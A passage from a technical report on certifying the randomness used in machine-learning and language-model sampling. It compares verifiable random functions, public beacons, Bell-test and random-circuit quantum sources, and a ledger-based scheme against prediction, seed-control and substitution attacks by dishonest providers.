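Prabhu and colleagues call the overhead of cryptographic methods "practically untenable" for machine learning, but their own results suggest otherwise, at least for private training, which RNGGuard's static mode slowed by only 16.5%.

NIST and ISO have not taken up these proposals in their main documents on random numbers. NIST decided in 2022 to revise its statistical tests, before Dahiya and colleagues published their paper, and its stated aims for the revision do not mention machine learning. Its plans for the next version of SP 800-90A, which will add a generator based on the SHAKE hash functions, do not mention it either (NIST, 2025). ISO/IEC 18031, ISO's standard for random bit generators, covers only cryptographic uses and excludes statistical testing (ISO, 2025).

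ETSI's guidelines for quantum generators cover the devices but not their use in AI. Its baseline security requirements for AI include a general principle on securing the supply chain, which a deployer could apply to a tampered copy of NumPy. But a laboratory would need more specific rules, for example on which distribution to expect and how many noise values to test.

### Verifiable functions and public beacons

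A certificate describes a product as it was when the laboratory tested it, whereas a verifiable random function (VRF) provides evidence about a single number. The VRF's owner has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Each input has exactly one valid output, which only the owner can compute but anyone can check.

In a toy version, the owner publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. For the input 4, the owner computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Anyone can check the 16 by computing 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original input. No other number from 0 to 32 passes this check. The owner hashes the 16 to get the random output. Real versions hash the input first and use far larger numbers.

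A provider could use a VRF to generate the seed for each answer from a number that the customer sends. The provider could not search for a convenient seed, because each input gives only one. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verifiable Random Sampling* that this protection fails if someone who can compute the outputs also influences the input. For example, if the provider could add its own request number to the input, it could try a thousand request numbers and use the one with the best result. Anyone who steals the key, or colludes with its owner, can also predict the outputs.

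A public beacon publishes signed random values on a fixed schedule. NIST's beacon issues 512 bits every minute, and drand, which several organisations run together, issues 256 bits every three seconds. Anyone can read the values, so they can't be used as privacy noise, but they can be used in audits. An auditor could use the next value to choose which of yesterday's answers to replay, so the provider would not have known in advance which ones would be checked.

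An engineer could similarly publish the hash of a model and the test images, then use a future beacon value as the seed for a robustness certificate. The engineer has to specify in advance which value will be used, because NIST's beacon issues 1,440 values a day and a dishonest engineer could otherwise try them all and keep the best result. If each certificate has a one in 1,000 chance of overstating the radius, the chance that at least one of the 1,440 does so is 76%.

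Users still have to trust the beacon's operators. If all the operators were dishonest, they could publish values prepared long in advance, and Yeoh and colleagues note that users would generally have no proof that the values were fresh.

### Randomness from an untrusted device

Some quantum experiments can show that numbers were unpredictable even if an attacker built the device. In a Bell test, two separated devices each receive a random bit and answer with a bit, without communicating. They win if their answers differ when both inputs are 1 and agree otherwise. Devices that always answer 0 win 75% of the time, and no strategy agreed in advance can do better. Devices that share entangled particles can win about 85% of the time. A win rate reliably above 75% therefore shows that nobody fixed all the answers beforehand.

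The win rate w also gives a lower limit on the min-entropy of one device's answer:

S = 8w − 4

H ≥ 1 − log₂(1 + √(2 − S²/4))

At a win rate of 80%, S is 2.4 and each round provides at least 0.19 bits of randomness. At the quantum maximum, each round provides one bit.

In 2025 researchers at NIST and the University of Colorado launched a public randomness beacon based on Bell tests with entangled photons. Over its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and published 512 bits for each successful attempt, an average of 1.1 bits per second. The bits are guaranteed to be random only if the devices could not communicate and their inputs were independent of them. Linked public records make later changes to the data visible, but remote users still rely on the operators to run the experiment properly.

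Another method needs only one quantum computer, which the client can reach over the internet. The client sends it random circuits, which are sequences of quantum operations. The computer runs each circuit and returns the string of bits it measures. Every circuit makes some strings likelier than others, so the client can score the answers. With N possible strings, the score is:

XEB = N × (average probability of the returned strings) − 1

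Suppose a tiny circuit has four possible strings, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. An honest computer would average a score of 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46, while random guessing would average 0. But a cheat who had calculated the probabilities could return the most likely string every time and score 1.0 with no randomness. The client therefore sets a deadline too short for an ordinary computer to simulate the circuits.

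A team led by JPMorganChase tried this in 2025 on a 56-qubit computer made by Quantinuum. The computer answered 30,010 circuits at just over two seconds each, and the team certified 71,313 bits of entropy, again about 1.1 bits per second. The team counted 55 bits for every answer that must have come from the quantum computer, minus a small correction. The total corresponds to only about 1,300 answers because the calculation allows for an adversary with enough computing power to fake the rest. The team calculated the scores on several supercomputers with a combined speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

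### Verifiable Random Sampling

The client in that experiment knew that the circuits were fresh and that the answers arrived on time, but couldn't prove either to anyone else. Yeoh and colleagues, who also work at JPMorganChase, propose using a public ledger such as a blockchain to solve this problem:

1. The client hashes the ledger's latest block together with an agreed input and a label for the session. The result determines the circuits, so nobody could prepare answers before the block appeared.
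2. The provider runs the circuits and posts its answers to the ledger, which records when they arrived.
3. A verifier reconstructs the circuits and checks the score and the deadline. It rejects the answers if the ledger contains an earlier response to the same request, which stops the client from making several attempts and choosing the best.
4. The verifier combines the answers with a second random input, using a function called an extractor, to produce almost perfectly uniform bits.

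Each part depends on an assumption that could fail.

| Part | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits from the ledger | Block hashes are unpredictable and block producers are honest | A block producer discards blocks with inconvenient hashes |
| Deadline | New blocks always appear within a fixed time | A late block gives the provider time to simulate circuits |
| Score test | The provider has limited ordinary computing power and no shortcut for finding likely strings | Somebody discovers a faster simulation method |
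| Extraction | The second input is independent of the answers and secret until the provider has posted them | A provider that knows the input adjusts its answers to suit |

The paper's claim that the method requires "neither a trust assumption nor a hardware assumption" is therefore too strong.

The deadline is a practical problem with existing ledgers. Bitcoin adds a block every ten minutes on average, but it has no maximum interval. If blocks arrive at random at that rate, about one in 400 takes more than an hour, or around 130 a year. Ethereum is much more regular, with one block planned every 12 seconds, but Quantinuum's computer could run only five or six circuits in that time. Even in ten minutes it could run only about 280, less than 1% of the number in the 2025 experiment. A working system would need a faster quantum computer or many rounds spread over successive blocks.

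Yeoh and colleagues also explain how to convert uniform samples into samples from any other distribution by rejecting some of them. In the earlier tablet example, the verifier would pick one of the four tokens with equal probability, then always accept "day", accept "morning" with probability 0.20/0.70, and so on. This takes 2.8 attempts per token on average. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and the same top probability, it would take 105,000 attempts, so the usual sampling methods are a better choice for language models.

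### Can certified randomness feed a sampler?

The table compares the average rates of these sources with the randomness a sampler uses. Inverse-CDF sampling needs one random number per token, assumed here to be 64 bits long, and Gumbel-max sampling needs the 4.8 megabits per token calculated earlier.

| Source | Bits per second | Inverse-CDF, one token | Gumbel-max, one token | 256-bit seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
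| Bell-test beacon (2025) | 1.1 | 58 seconds | 50 days | 4 minutes |
| Random circuits (2025) | 1.1 | 58 seconds | 50 days | 4 minutes |
| NIST's ordinary beacon | 8.5 | 7.5 seconds | 6.5 days | 30 seconds |
| drand | 85 | 0.75 seconds | 16 hours | 3 seconds |

Sampling methods that use less randomness would not make up the shortfall. The tablet example has a Shannon entropy of 1.2 bits per token, which is the least randomness any method could use on average. At 1.1 bits per second, either of the 2025 experiments would supply enough randomness for less than one such token per second, shared among all of a provider's users.

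These sources can therefore only provide seeds. At 1.1 bits per second, an operator would get about 370 seeds of 256 bits a day. The operator could use a CSPRNG to derive separate seeds for many conversations from each one, and outsiders could still check that the operator had not chosen the original seed. If the numbers also have to be secret, the operator must mix in a secret value, because anyone can read a public seed.

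A verifiable random function (VRF) is more practical than certified quantum randomness for ordinary chatbot answers. An ordinary processor can compute thousands of outputs per second, and the customer can check a proof immediately without a supercomputer. Certified quantum randomness makes more sense for occasional public decisions, such as choosing the seed for a safety evaluation when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

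### Which attackers each scheme stops

| Scheme | Prediction | Seed control | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-90A | Stops it if the seed is secret | No protection | No protection |
| SP 800-90B | Protects against guessable seeds | No protection once the bits leave the source | No protection |
| SP 800-90C, FIPS 140-3 and AIS 20/31 | Stop it if the software uses the certified generator | Protect only inside the certified product | No protection for an outside sampler |
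| VRF | Stops anyone without the key | Stops it if the provider cannot influence the input | Needs a replay check |
| Public beacon | No protection after publication | Stops it if the user names the value in advance and the operators are honest | Needs a replay check |
| Bell test or random circuits | Stop it until the bits become public | Stop it if the test's assumptions hold | Needs a replay check |

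Proof that a seed is genuine does not show that the sampler used it. A customer could receive a valid VRF proof with an answer in which a hook had forced "hour" instead of "day". Only a replay check from the verified seed would reveal this.
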